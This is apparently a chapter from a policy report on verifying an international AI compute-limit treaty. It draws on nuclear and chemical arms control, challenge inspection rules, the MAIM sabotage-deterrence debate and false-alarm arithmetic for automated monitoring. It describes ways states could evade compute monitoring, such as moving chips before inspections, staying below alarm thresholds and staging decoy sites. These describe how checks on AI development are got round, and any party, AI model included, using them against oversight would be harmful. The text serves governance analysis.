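A government can use a threshold to decide what to do about one suspicion. Before it signs an agreement, it also needs to know whether it would notice a violation soon enough to do anything. Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, gave the Senate the best-known standard for this in 1988, when it was considering the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He defined "effective verification" to mean that if the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States could "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny it the benefit of the violation.

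Nitze's standard tolerates small violations and doesn't require certainty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, American officials in the 1970s had used a similar test called "adequate verification". The Reagan administration found it too weak. It believed that the Soviet Union would break some rules even without gaining a military advantage, and it wanted to be able to detect and answer those violations too. The research service found that the two standards looked much alike in practice once officials were defending a treaty.

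James Baker, secretary of state during the later START talks on long-range weapons, added that the United States should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk (Ford 2009, *FMCT Verification*). A comparable pattern under a compute limit might be a dozen undeclared clusters slightly above 16 H100-equivalents. None would be dangerous alone, but together they would suggest that a state was testing whether its violations would be detected.

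The Senate report criticised Nitze's definition for leaving out deterrence, since the best verification prevents violations. The omission may have been only in the wording. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, from the same debate, defined effective verification in nearly the same terms and added that the ability to detect and respond also deters violations.

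"Respond effectively" is the more demanding part of the standard. Under New START, the United States kept spare warheads that it could load onto its missiles if Russia cheated. Because this reserve reduced what Russia could gain by cheating, the United States did not need to detect violations as early. The Senate report contrasts this with the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. When the United States learned of that violation, it could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for biological attack, although the publicity damaged Soviet prestige.

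Governments could keep a similar reserve under a compute limit, such as idle chips and a team ready to resume training. This would help if the danger were a cheating state gaining a lead over its rivals, but not if it were an AI system that nobody could control, because building a second such system would not remove the danger from the first. An agreement meant to prevent loss of control therefore has to stop the violation itself, and needs earlier detection than one meant to preserve a balance of power.

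The amount that counts as significant also depends on what everyone else is allowed to have. Ford gives the example of China, which he estimated had 200 to 300 nuclear weapons in 2009. Material for another 30 would not have overturned the strategic balance. But in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, a violation would be significant almost as soon as it began. A strict ban on advanced AI resembles nuclear abolition, since the first prohibited system could be decisive. A limit that let every party keep similarly capable systems would be closer to the China example.

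Experts who apply the same standard can reach opposite verdicts. The Senate committee judged New START effectively verifiable, as long as the government gave verification high priority. In an article for the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a former staff member of the congressional intelligence committees called its verification far less effective than that of its predecessor, START, and criticised it for leaving a way to break out of the limits quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) restates Nitze's test as detecting cheating before the cheater gains a strategic advantage. Applying that version requires judging when the advantage would begin, and sensors cannot measure that.

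### Significant quantities and timely detection

Nuclear inspectors have defined "significant" and "in time" with numbers. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. For natural uranium, which needs much more processing, it is 10 tonnes. The 73 tonnes that inspectors found in Syria are about seven significant quantities.

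The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. This conversion time is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The estimates assume that the state has already built its conversion plants, tested the processes, and made the rest of the bomb. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should aim to detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time. They may take longer in countries where the IAEA has concluded that nothing is undeclared.

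Together these numbers determine how often inspectors visit. At each facility, they try to establish that nobody has removed a significant quantity over an accounting period, and they return often enough to notice a sudden removal in time. The IAEA can also set a target for the probability of detection.

Applied to compute, a significant quantity might be the number of chips that could break the training limit within a chosen time. If the limit is *F* FLOP, each chip performs *r* FLOP per second and the time is *t* seconds, that number is

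*N* = *F* / (*r* × *t*).

The table uses the earlier optimistic assumptions, under which one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second.

| Training limit | Chips needed to reach it in 1 month | In 3 months | In 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 | 130 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | 1,300 | 320 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 390,000 | 130,000 | 32,000 |

Which column to use depends on how quickly governments can respond. Suppose they need three months to notice that chips are missing, find the site, agree on what the evidence shows and stop the work. Any hidden cluster with more than 130 chips would reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP before they intervened. Smaller clusters would leave enough time, but outside observers have little chance of finding them.

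Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, breaking the limit within those three months would take a cluster of more than 130,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. The looser limit is therefore much easier to verify by Nitze's standard, provided that any model a state can train below it is safe enough to tolerate.

Agencies would have more time if they watched for the steps a state must take before it can train anything, which are obtaining chips, moving them, and powering them up. The IAEA defines detection time as the time available to detect a step toward a bomb, and that step can come long before the bomb is finished. Missing chips could serve as a similar early warning. The 90-day register updates in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be too slow on their own. A state that removed 1,000 chips from a declared site the day after an update could use them for seven training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP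 each before the next update was due. The draft's cameras and inspections would have to reveal the removal within days.

Inspectors could follow the IAEA's caution about bomb-making and assume that a hidden data hall is already wired and ready for the chips. This would exaggerate the danger in most cases. But if they assumed that the state still had to build the hall, they would be relying on a delay they could not check.

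A significant quantity of compute would shrink as training methods improved, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was 30 years ago. At the threefold annual improvement mentioned earlier, the 130 chips in the table would fall to about 14 after two years. That is below the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for undeclared clusters, so the parties would have to lower the cluster limit as well as the training limit.

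Late detection is also less useful for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors who learn of a diversion late may still recover the plutonium, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy and hide in many places. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and consequences agreed in advance. For a hidden site, the warning would have to come from missing chips, construction or an insider.

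### Three inspections or seven

Even a regime with exact quantities and deadlines leaves some chance that a violation will go unnoticed, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Daley illustrates this with the negotiations on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, and each visit would also have been an opportunity to spy.

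The two governments also disagreed about how inspections would work, among other things, and they never settled on a number. The treaty they signed later that year allowed underground tests to continue, which the Congressional Research Service attributes partly to the dispute over inspections.

Daley argues that neither number came from the science. An invented example shows why it couldn't have. Suppose seismologists record 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them caused by secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections give them a 28 percent chance of visiting at least one test site, and seven give them a 55 percent chance. Seven is better, but the calculation doesn't show whether 55 percent is enough, or whether 28 percent would already deter a government from testing.

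For this argument, Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. In his account of her work, technical evidence narrows the range of plausible conclusions, because instruments have known limits and evasion has drawbacks. Political leaders then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that deciding whether a state has complied or cheated is essentially a political judgement.

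Gallagher's history also shows how people can exploit technical uncertainty. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this was, because it depended on the rock, the digging and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult the evasion would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

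Daley expects the same argument over compute. Negotiators will have to decide how large a hidden run they must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. They will also have to decide how to add up the compute in a run split across several sites. Some objections will expose real defects, but others will come from people who don't want any agreement and can always describe another way to cheat.

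If the standard is political, a government that wants an agreement can also commit the opposite abuse by declaring weak verification good enough. In 2009, during the debate about a treaty to end production of nuclear material for weapons, Ford described American hawks' fear that officials would label whatever half-measures they could negotiate "effective verification". Gallagher's point describes well how governments choose a standard, but some choices are still easier to defend than others, and a government that accepts a 45 percent chance of missing a violation should at least say so.

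Daley adds that fear of espionage and doubt about compliance can reinforce each other. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI tools could make this worse, because software that finds a prohibited training run could also extract military or commercial secrets from the same data.

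Daley offers ways to slow this cycle but not to end it. Before negotiating positions harden, the parties could jointly test what each method detects and what it reveals by accident, and publish ranges of uncertainty. An international group of scientists did similar work for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it took two decades. Daley presents the cycle as a plausible mechanism and has no AI agreement to test it on. The 1963 talks fit the early part of the cycle, since the fear of spying was a reason for fewer inspections and the demand for assurance was a reason for more.

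### Whether states can see well enough to deter by sabotage

Sabotage has the highest threshold in the table, yet one prominent proposal relies on it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain total dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They expect the threatened state to disable the project first, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles. If every state knows this, none should try to gain such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

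Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), objects that states can't observe each other well enough for this. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. If the United States then sabotaged the project, it would be making an unprovoked attack and might start a war. It could also miss a breakthrough and let its rival win.

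Arnold gives several reasons to expect such errors. Chips and datacenters are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can substitute for more hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress might also be too sudden, or spread over too many laboratories, for agencies to follow. The necessary spying could itself provoke a crisis, since a state that has penetrated a rival's laboratory to watch it can also steal from it. He fears that each side would decide to strike first because it knew the other might.

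In his scenario, both *B* and *C* in the threshold are enormous, and *p* is unreliable. A state can't solve this by changing how much certainty it demands, because waiting for more might let the rival finish, and acting on less would mean attacking innocent projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, not just under MAIM. States would spy on each other and consider sabotage even without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would make this less dangerous because it recommends discussing red lines, verifying what rivals are doing, and starting with mild measures that leave time to back down. If a state ignored the mild measures and fortified its datacenters, others would have much better evidence of its intentions.

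They also dispute that events would move too fast. The red line they propose is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without humans. They write that most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point. They don't accept that a red line must be precise. Nobody has yet taken down the American power grid, though American generals have only hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack and haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be.

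The reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from. It doesn't show that states can see well enough, which was Arnold's main point, and Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. Gradual escalation fits the logic of the threshold, since a government can take mild steps at a low probability and learn from the reaction before it considers severe ones. But the reaction may be hard to interpret, because a company that fortifies a datacenter might be planning a bid for dominance or might be protecting itself from thieves and saboteurs, including saboteurs sent under MAIM.

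MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds that the plan for getting better visibility is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. That threat is credible only if the state making it can tell when a rival has crossed the red line, and if the red line is automated research, the state would need the inspections to tell. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. If it would only slow one, *B* is smaller than the threat implies. Lowering *B* from 20 to 10 in the table would raise the threshold for sabotage from 90 percent to about 95 percent.

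In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough personal probabilities for the argument, with China as the state that feels threatened. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60 percent likely that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he thinks it 60 percent likely that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. He adds that even if such a standoff emerged, its survival would depend on verification, because a state that can't confirm its rival's restraint is under pressure to cheat first.

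MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at chip production or at large concentrations of computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja say that transparency measures could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. A compute limit is one such line. Agencies would count the chips in a building instead of judging how close a rival is to superintelligence, which even the rival's engineers may not know. That makes a high *p* attainable for sites that agencies can find and inspect. A compute limit doesn't resolve Arnold's worry about algorithms, because a state could still make a breakthrough with the chips it is allowed to keep.

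## How a challenge inspection is requested and approved

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, requested by another party to an agreement. As the earlier thresholds suggest, a government can reasonably request one while it still has serious doubts. The procedure largely determines whether inspectors get into the building before anyone removes the evidence.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most developed procedure for challenge inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers the convention. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues models its challenge inspections on this procedure but changes some of the most important terms.

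### A chemical weapons request, step by step

Suppose a government suspects that a factory abroad is filling shells with nerve agent. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, encourages it to first ask the accused state for an explanation, which that state has 10 days to provide. But any party to the treaty may skip this step and immediately request an inspection of any location on another party's territory.

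The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, lists what the request must contain: the state to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule the state may have broken, and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The convention sets no minimum standard of proof. The accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the OPCW must notify the accused state, which leaves less time for a leak.

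The Director-General checks that the request is complete, without judging whether it is convincing, and preparations begin. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It may then dispute the boundary of the site, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival. With the minimum notice, the state can therefore delay the search until five days after it is notified. The search may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

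The Director-General picks the inspectors from the OPCW's own staff and leaves out nationals of both the accuser and the accused. The accuser may propose an observer. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. Inside the site, the host may cover equipment and restrict access to protect unrelated secrets, an arrangement called managed access.

The inspectors write a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. Their final report goes to every party and describes what they found and how well the host cooperated. The council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser abused that right, it may have to pay some of the costs.

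This timetable would be too slow for a small AI cluster. A hundred H100s fill 13 servers of eight chips each, which would fit in one truck. The host doesn't have to start recording departing vehicles until 12 hours after the inspectors land, which is 24 hours after it is notified if it gets the minimum notice. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they may check departing trucks, but not people or private cars. For larger clusters, the training run could be over before the inspectors got in. On the earlier optimistic assumptions, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, so they could finish four such runs in five days.

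### Four procedures compared

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but it contains a full inspection procedure. Its sensor network monitors for underground explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. A party can base a request on these data or on its own technical means. Because a tremor can be located only roughly, inspectors may search an area up to 50 kilometres across. They have 60 days, which the council can extend to 130.

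Nuclear special inspections, by contrast, don't require a state to make an accusation. The IAEA can ask for one when the information it gets from a state and from routine inspections isn't enough for it to do its job. It must consult the state first, and if they can't agree, the IAEA's 35-government Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty (not in force) | Nuclear special inspection | Draft AI agreement |
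|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any party | Any party | The IAEA | Any party, or the council itself |
| Grounds | All appropriate information behind the suspicion | Sensor data or a state's own technical evidence | The available information is inadequate | Credible information about dangerous AI activities |
| Decision | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the council block it within 12 hours | At least 30 of 51 council members must approve within 96 hours | Agreement with the state, or a demand from the Board | All council members must agree; no deadline |
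| Speed | Access within 108 hours of arrival | Arrival within six days of the request | As agreed or demanded | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Inspectors | OPCW staff, with no nationals of either side | The treaty organisation's inspectors | IAEA staff | People whom both sides approve |
| Who gets the findings | All parties | All parties | The IAEA's Board | The Executive Council |

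Under the draft AI agreement, "dangerous AI activities" include the preparatory steps that its other articles restrict. An accuser could therefore argue that an undeclared cluster was grounds for an inspection, without showing that anyone had used it for training. The draft doesn't define "credible information", so the council would have to decide case by case whether a source, such as one unnamed employee, was credible.

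The 24-hour deadline is much tighter than the one for chemical inspections. Until it passes, officials from a party may watch the site and search any people or vehicles leaving it, including the private cars that chemical inspectors have to let through. The draft doesn't explain how the officials would get there in time. It suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, but a state could put a hidden cluster much further away.

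The deadline also doesn't start until the council calls for an inspection. An accuser that first asks for an explanation must wait up to five days for it, and the council can then take as long as it likes to decide. If the accused state learns of the request at the start, it could have weeks to move its chips.

Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. An accused state could use this to repeatedly reject candidates, so the Technical Body would keep lists of inspectors the parties had already agreed on. The findings go to the Executive Council, and a smaller country that requested the inspection has no explicit right to see them. Inspectors are supposed to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but a third country may still worry about its secrets because the Technical Body withholds nothing from the United States and China.

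### Two versions of Article X

The inspection terms exist in two versions with different voting rules. The version of *Article X* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a majority of the Executive Council to approve an inspection or to change the cap of 20 inspections a year in any one state. The version in the paper by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for both decisions. Both versions have the cap, the 24-hour deadline, the requirement for credible information and the rule that both sides approve the inspectors.

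The versions also differ on who inspects. In the online version, an international agency sends its own officials. The paper refers only to inspectors whom both sides approve, and has the Technical Body keep the lists. It also adds the independent American and Chinese verification efforts, which the online version doesn't mention. On all these points, the paper gives governments more power and the international body less.

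Consensus matters so much because the paper's council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and either could block an inspection. A majority rule would have the same effect at that size, since a majority of two is two. The rules would differ in effect only if the council grew. With 15 members, eight could approve an inspection under a majority rule, but a single member could block it under the consensus rule.

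### How the voting rule shifts the burden

The OPCW's council has 41 members, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Under the convention, blocking an inspection takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, even though the accuser and the accused can't take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, the accused has to persuade 31 of the other 39 members within 12 hours, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them don't vote.

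Under the test ban treaty, a government that requests an inspection needs 30 votes in favour, so abstentions help the accused. Suppose that on each council 40 percent of members favour an inspection, 30 percent oppose it, and 30 percent abstain to avoid giving offence. About 12 members of the chemical council would vote to block the inspection, far short of the 31 needed, so it would go ahead. On the test ban council, about 20 members would vote to approve it, 10 short of the number required, and the request would fail.

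The grounds for the decision also differ. A weak case is not necessarily frivolous, so under the chemical rule an accuser could get an inspection at the 20 percent probability used earlier as an illustrative threshold. The 30 governments needed to approve a test ban inspection might want better evidence. That protects innocent states from speculative inspections, but the delay and the need for extra evidence both help a guilty state.

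The draft AI agreement puts the heaviest burden on the accuser. China and the United States must each consent to any challenge inspection on their own territory, so these inspections are compulsory for every party except the two best placed to build a large secret project. Scher and colleagues designed the council this way because they think no agreement could work without both countries.

Oddly, this means the United States would need China's permission to inspect a Chinese datacenter but not to sabotage or bomb it in cases where the draft permits that, because the council reviews such attacks only afterwards.

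Adopting the chemical weapons rule that excludes the accused from the decision would solve the problem, but it would be a drastic change. In a council of two, only the accuser would vote, so each power could inspect the other whenever it liked. The cap of 20 inspections a year would then be the main protection against abuse. Washington and Beijing might accept that as a fair exchange, or they might think it would encourage spying.

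The chemical rule is also limited, because it keeps the accused state out of the vote on whether to inspect but lets it take part when the council reviews the findings. In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* (2025), the UK government objected to Russia's candidacy for the council on the grounds that a state that breaks the convention shouldn't help decide how to apply it.

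A cap on inspections also makes good intelligence more valuable. In the earlier hypothetical example, 8 percent of sites that software had flagged were covert datacenters, compared with 82 percent of sites where independent power records and a human source agreed with the software. Twenty inspections of the first group would find one or two covert datacenters, and twenty of the second would find about 16. A cheating state could exploit the cap by making empty warehouses look suspicious so that its rivals use up the year's inspections on them.

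### North Korea, 1993

The best-known demand for a special inspection began with a discrepancy between North Korea's declaration and laboratory results. North Korea opened its nuclear sites to the IAEA in 1992 and declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so more than once, so it might have had more plutonium than it declared.

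Radioactive waste from reprocessing could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. American satellite images showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex where North Korea appeared to be storing such waste and had tried to disguise the fact. In February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme.

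Later that month, the IAEA showed the images to its Board, an unusual use of one country's intelligence in an international body. The Board called on North Korea to let the inspectors in. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the Board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

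North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but still didn't admit inspectors to the two sites. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor in return for energy aid. The two governments put off the full accounting for years, and the deal collapsed before the accounting took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

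Scher and colleagues cite the case as an example of intelligence helping an inspectorate, and it did help up to the demand for an inspection. The samples and the images came from different sources and pointed to the same conclusion. The Board could look at the images instead of taking the American government's word for what they showed. Blix made the request on behalf of the IAEA, so the procedure didn't depend on one state's accusation.

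But the inspectors never got the access they had asked for. Their demand turned a technical argument about samples into an open refusal, which other governments could judge much more easily. A refused demand for access to a suspected datacenter could have the same effect, but it would not reveal what the chips had been computing, and a state might prefer to leave the agreement, as North Korea eventually did.

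### Why nobody has requested a chemical inspection

By late November 2026, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had been in force for 29 years. The OPCW still prepared for one. Its members asked it to keep a high standard of readiness and to tell the council of any problems, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2021).

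Some past cases have been suitable for a challenge inspection. In April 2018 the United States and its allies fired missiles at sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. The law journal article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) repeats a question from the arms control expert Paul Walker, who asked why the United States didn't request an inspection if it knew enough about these sites to bomb them. The Pentagon acknowledged that Syria probably still had some ability to attack again after the strikes.

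Sudan is a more recent and clearer case. The United States concluded that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024, and it imposed sanctions. In a speech to the OPCW's council in July 2026, it said inspectors should have immediate and unrestricted access, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). But the United States did not request a challenge inspection, even though any party can start one by filing a request and Sudan would have needed 31 votes to stop it.

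In September, press investigations described a secret programme to fill bombs with chlorine. Several governments then used the milder procedure of asking Sudan for clarification, according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026). Eighteen experts said the OPCW could proceed with a challenge inspection, an investigation of alleged use or a technical assistance mission, according to *اتهامات «الكيماوي» تلاحق الجيش السوداني*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In November, Britain again asked Sudan to investigate itself.

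*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* argues that states don't invoke challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. This fits Syria, which had Russia's support. But a patron needs 30 other members' votes to block an inspection in the OPCW's council, so it must protect the suspected state in other ways, perhaps by retaliating against the accuser or vetoing any punishment in the UN Security Council. It is also less clear that this explains why the United States didn't request an inspection of Sudan, which it had openly accused and sanctioned.

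Another possible reason is that a request must include the information behind it, and governments don't like to expose their sources. The OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November that nobody had given her staff detailed information on Sudan. She asked governments to share evidence, confidentially if necessary, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because newspapers had by then published accounts of videos, documents and messages from the alleged programme, and a government could have based a request on those.

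An inspection might also find nothing. Chlorine disperses quickly and has many legal uses, and the press investigations claimed that the army had hidden evidence. Inspectors arriving two years after the alleged attacks, in the middle of a civil war, could easily have produced an inconclusive report, which the government would then have presented as proof of its innocence. The government has already used weaker material this way. *Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays* (2026), published by Sudan's state news agency, SUNA, took Dallafior's complaint about missing information as a sign that the accusations lacked evidence.

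Governments have other options that leave them more control. The United States could impose sanctions based solely on its own conclusions. Requesting clarification is easier still and commits nobody to a result. Under the convention, parties should try consultation first whenever possible.

Money has also recently become an obstacle. The OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its full share, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Dallafior planned to pause operational activities in December. The United States was therefore withholding money for the immediate inspections it had demanded. But this shortage is too recent to explain the previous decades.

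A more hopeful explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations, so nobody needs to carry one out. Syria and Sudan are evidence against this, at least for governments fighting a war.

No government has explained its decision in enough detail to settle the matter. The Sudan case makes the voting rule an unlikely explanation, because the rule strongly favours the accuser. Fear of a useless or embarrassing result seems the most plausible reason there, and it would apply equally to a datacenter whose chips could be removed within a day. If so, governments could leave the inspection right in an AI agreement unused even if its voting rule favoured the accuser.

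### Who inspects whom

Some treaties have governments inspect each other, while others leave the work to an international body. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counted who does the inspecting, using a database of arms control agreements from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The database contains 99 arrangements for verifying compliance, in treaties from 1959 to 2015. The paper came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, where the centre had several teams analyse the database.

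| Type of agreement | Arrangements | States inspect each other | An international body inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two states | 61 | 58 (95%) | 3 (5%) |
| Among more than two states | 38 | 20 (53%) | 18 (47%) |

Two states can fairly easily arrange to inspect each other, but a hundred states would have 4,950 pairs to organise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. They recommend a new inspectorate for any AI treaty with many members.

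International bodies conduct an even larger share of challenge inspections, 9 of the 13 in the database, although they run only about a fifth of all the arrangements. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an inspector's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. But the numbers are small, and they cover what treaties allow rather than what inspectors have done, so the chemical inspection that nobody has requested counts as much as one that happens every month.

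The draft AI agreement combines the two models, so the historical pattern doesn't show clearly which kind of inspector would suit it.

Agreements between two states also tend to have stronger verification on paper. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how much inspectors may see and whether a state can delay or reject an inspection. The three highest scores went to American treaties with Moscow on nuclear missiles, and START I scored highest, with 59. The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, scored 19. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks. They conclude that negotiators should prioritize deep access and automatic inspections. But they chose the weights for each feature themselves and didn't test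 whether treaties with higher scores caught more cheating.

### Inspections without an accuser

If governments are unwilling to accuse each other, an agreement could let a technical warning start the inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a worldwide monitoring network that would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with measurements operators volunteer. An anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to request one.

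They don't estimate how often such a system would be wrong, and they leave calibrating the triggers to later work. An invented example shows why calibration matters. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 sites in one country, two of which are violating the agreement, and it flags both within a year. Inspectors may visit 20 sites a year, the cap in the draft AI agreement, and they choose them at random from those flagged.

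| Chance that an innocent site causes a false alarm in a year | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are violators | Chance that 20 inspections reach at least one violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 499 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 10% | 100 | 2% | 36% |
| 2% | 20 | 9% | Above 99% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 67% | 100% |

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many false alarms if it checks often. If it wrongly flags an innocent site in 1 percent of checks, and the errors are independent, monthly checks will flag about 11 percent of innocent sites over a year and daily checks will flag 97 percent. To keep the share of violators among flagged sites above the 20 percent threshold used earlier for requesting an inspection, the network in this example could flag no more than eight innocent sites a year, or 0.8 percent.

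The example also assumes, optimistically, that the network catches every violator. The network would probably work best at declared datacenters, where operators supply measurements. A government with a hidden site would supply none and could falsify the grid data. It might also learn which readings set off an alarm and stay just below them, or set off alarms at compliant sites to exhaust the inspectors.

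The test ban treaty has a network of 337 monitoring facilities, but its designers chose not to make inspections automatic. A state has to request an inspection, and 30 council members have to approve it. The draft AI agreement goes slightly further, because its council can propose an inspection based on the Technical Body's own analysis, without a state having to make an accusation. The United States and China would still both have to agree.

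A less ambitious approach would be for an alarm to automatically trigger a request for an explanation instead of an inspection. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it. A false alarm would create some paperwork for its target, and inspectors could save their 20 visits for sites whose owners had no good answer. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, 9 percent of flagged sites would be violators, which is too few to justify an inspection under the earlier thresholds but enough to justify a private query. A guilty owner would still have up to five days to move the chips, so someone would have to watch the site in the meantime.

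## When a state will let inspectors in

An inspection is diplomatically feasible if the accusing government thinks it is worth requesting and the accused government would rather admit inspectors than refuse them. The accuser may risk losing a source or being embarrassed by a search of an empty building. A vote for an inspection doesn't guarantee access. North Korea kept inspectors out in 1993 even though the IAEA's Board had demanded that it admit them.

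The accused state's choice comes down to a comparison. Let *E* be the harm it would suffer from whatever inspectors learned beyond the question of compliance, and *R* the harm it would suffer from refusing, such as sanctions or the collapse of the agreement. An innocent state should admit the inspectors if *E* < *R*. A guilty state also has to reckon with getting caught. If inspectors would find the violation with probability *d*, and the state would then suffer a harm of *G*, it should admit them only if

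*E* + *dG* < *R*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *R* at 10 and *G* at 40.

| Situation (illustration) | Cost of admitting inspectors if innocent | Cost if guilty | Who admits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few secrets at risk (*E* = 6), evidence hard to remove (*d* = 50%) | 6 | 26 | Only an innocent state |
| Many secrets at risk (*E* = 12), evidence hard to remove (*d* = 50%) | 12 | 32 | Neither |
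| Few secrets at risk (*E* = 6), evidence easy to remove (*d* = 5%) | 6 | 8 | Both |

A state's decision to accept or refuse an inspection helps show whether it is breaking the limits only when the inspection would put few secrets at risk and evidence of a violation is hard to remove. At a datacenter, many secrets may well be at risk and the evidence may well be easy to remove.

### Why proof of compliance exposes secrets

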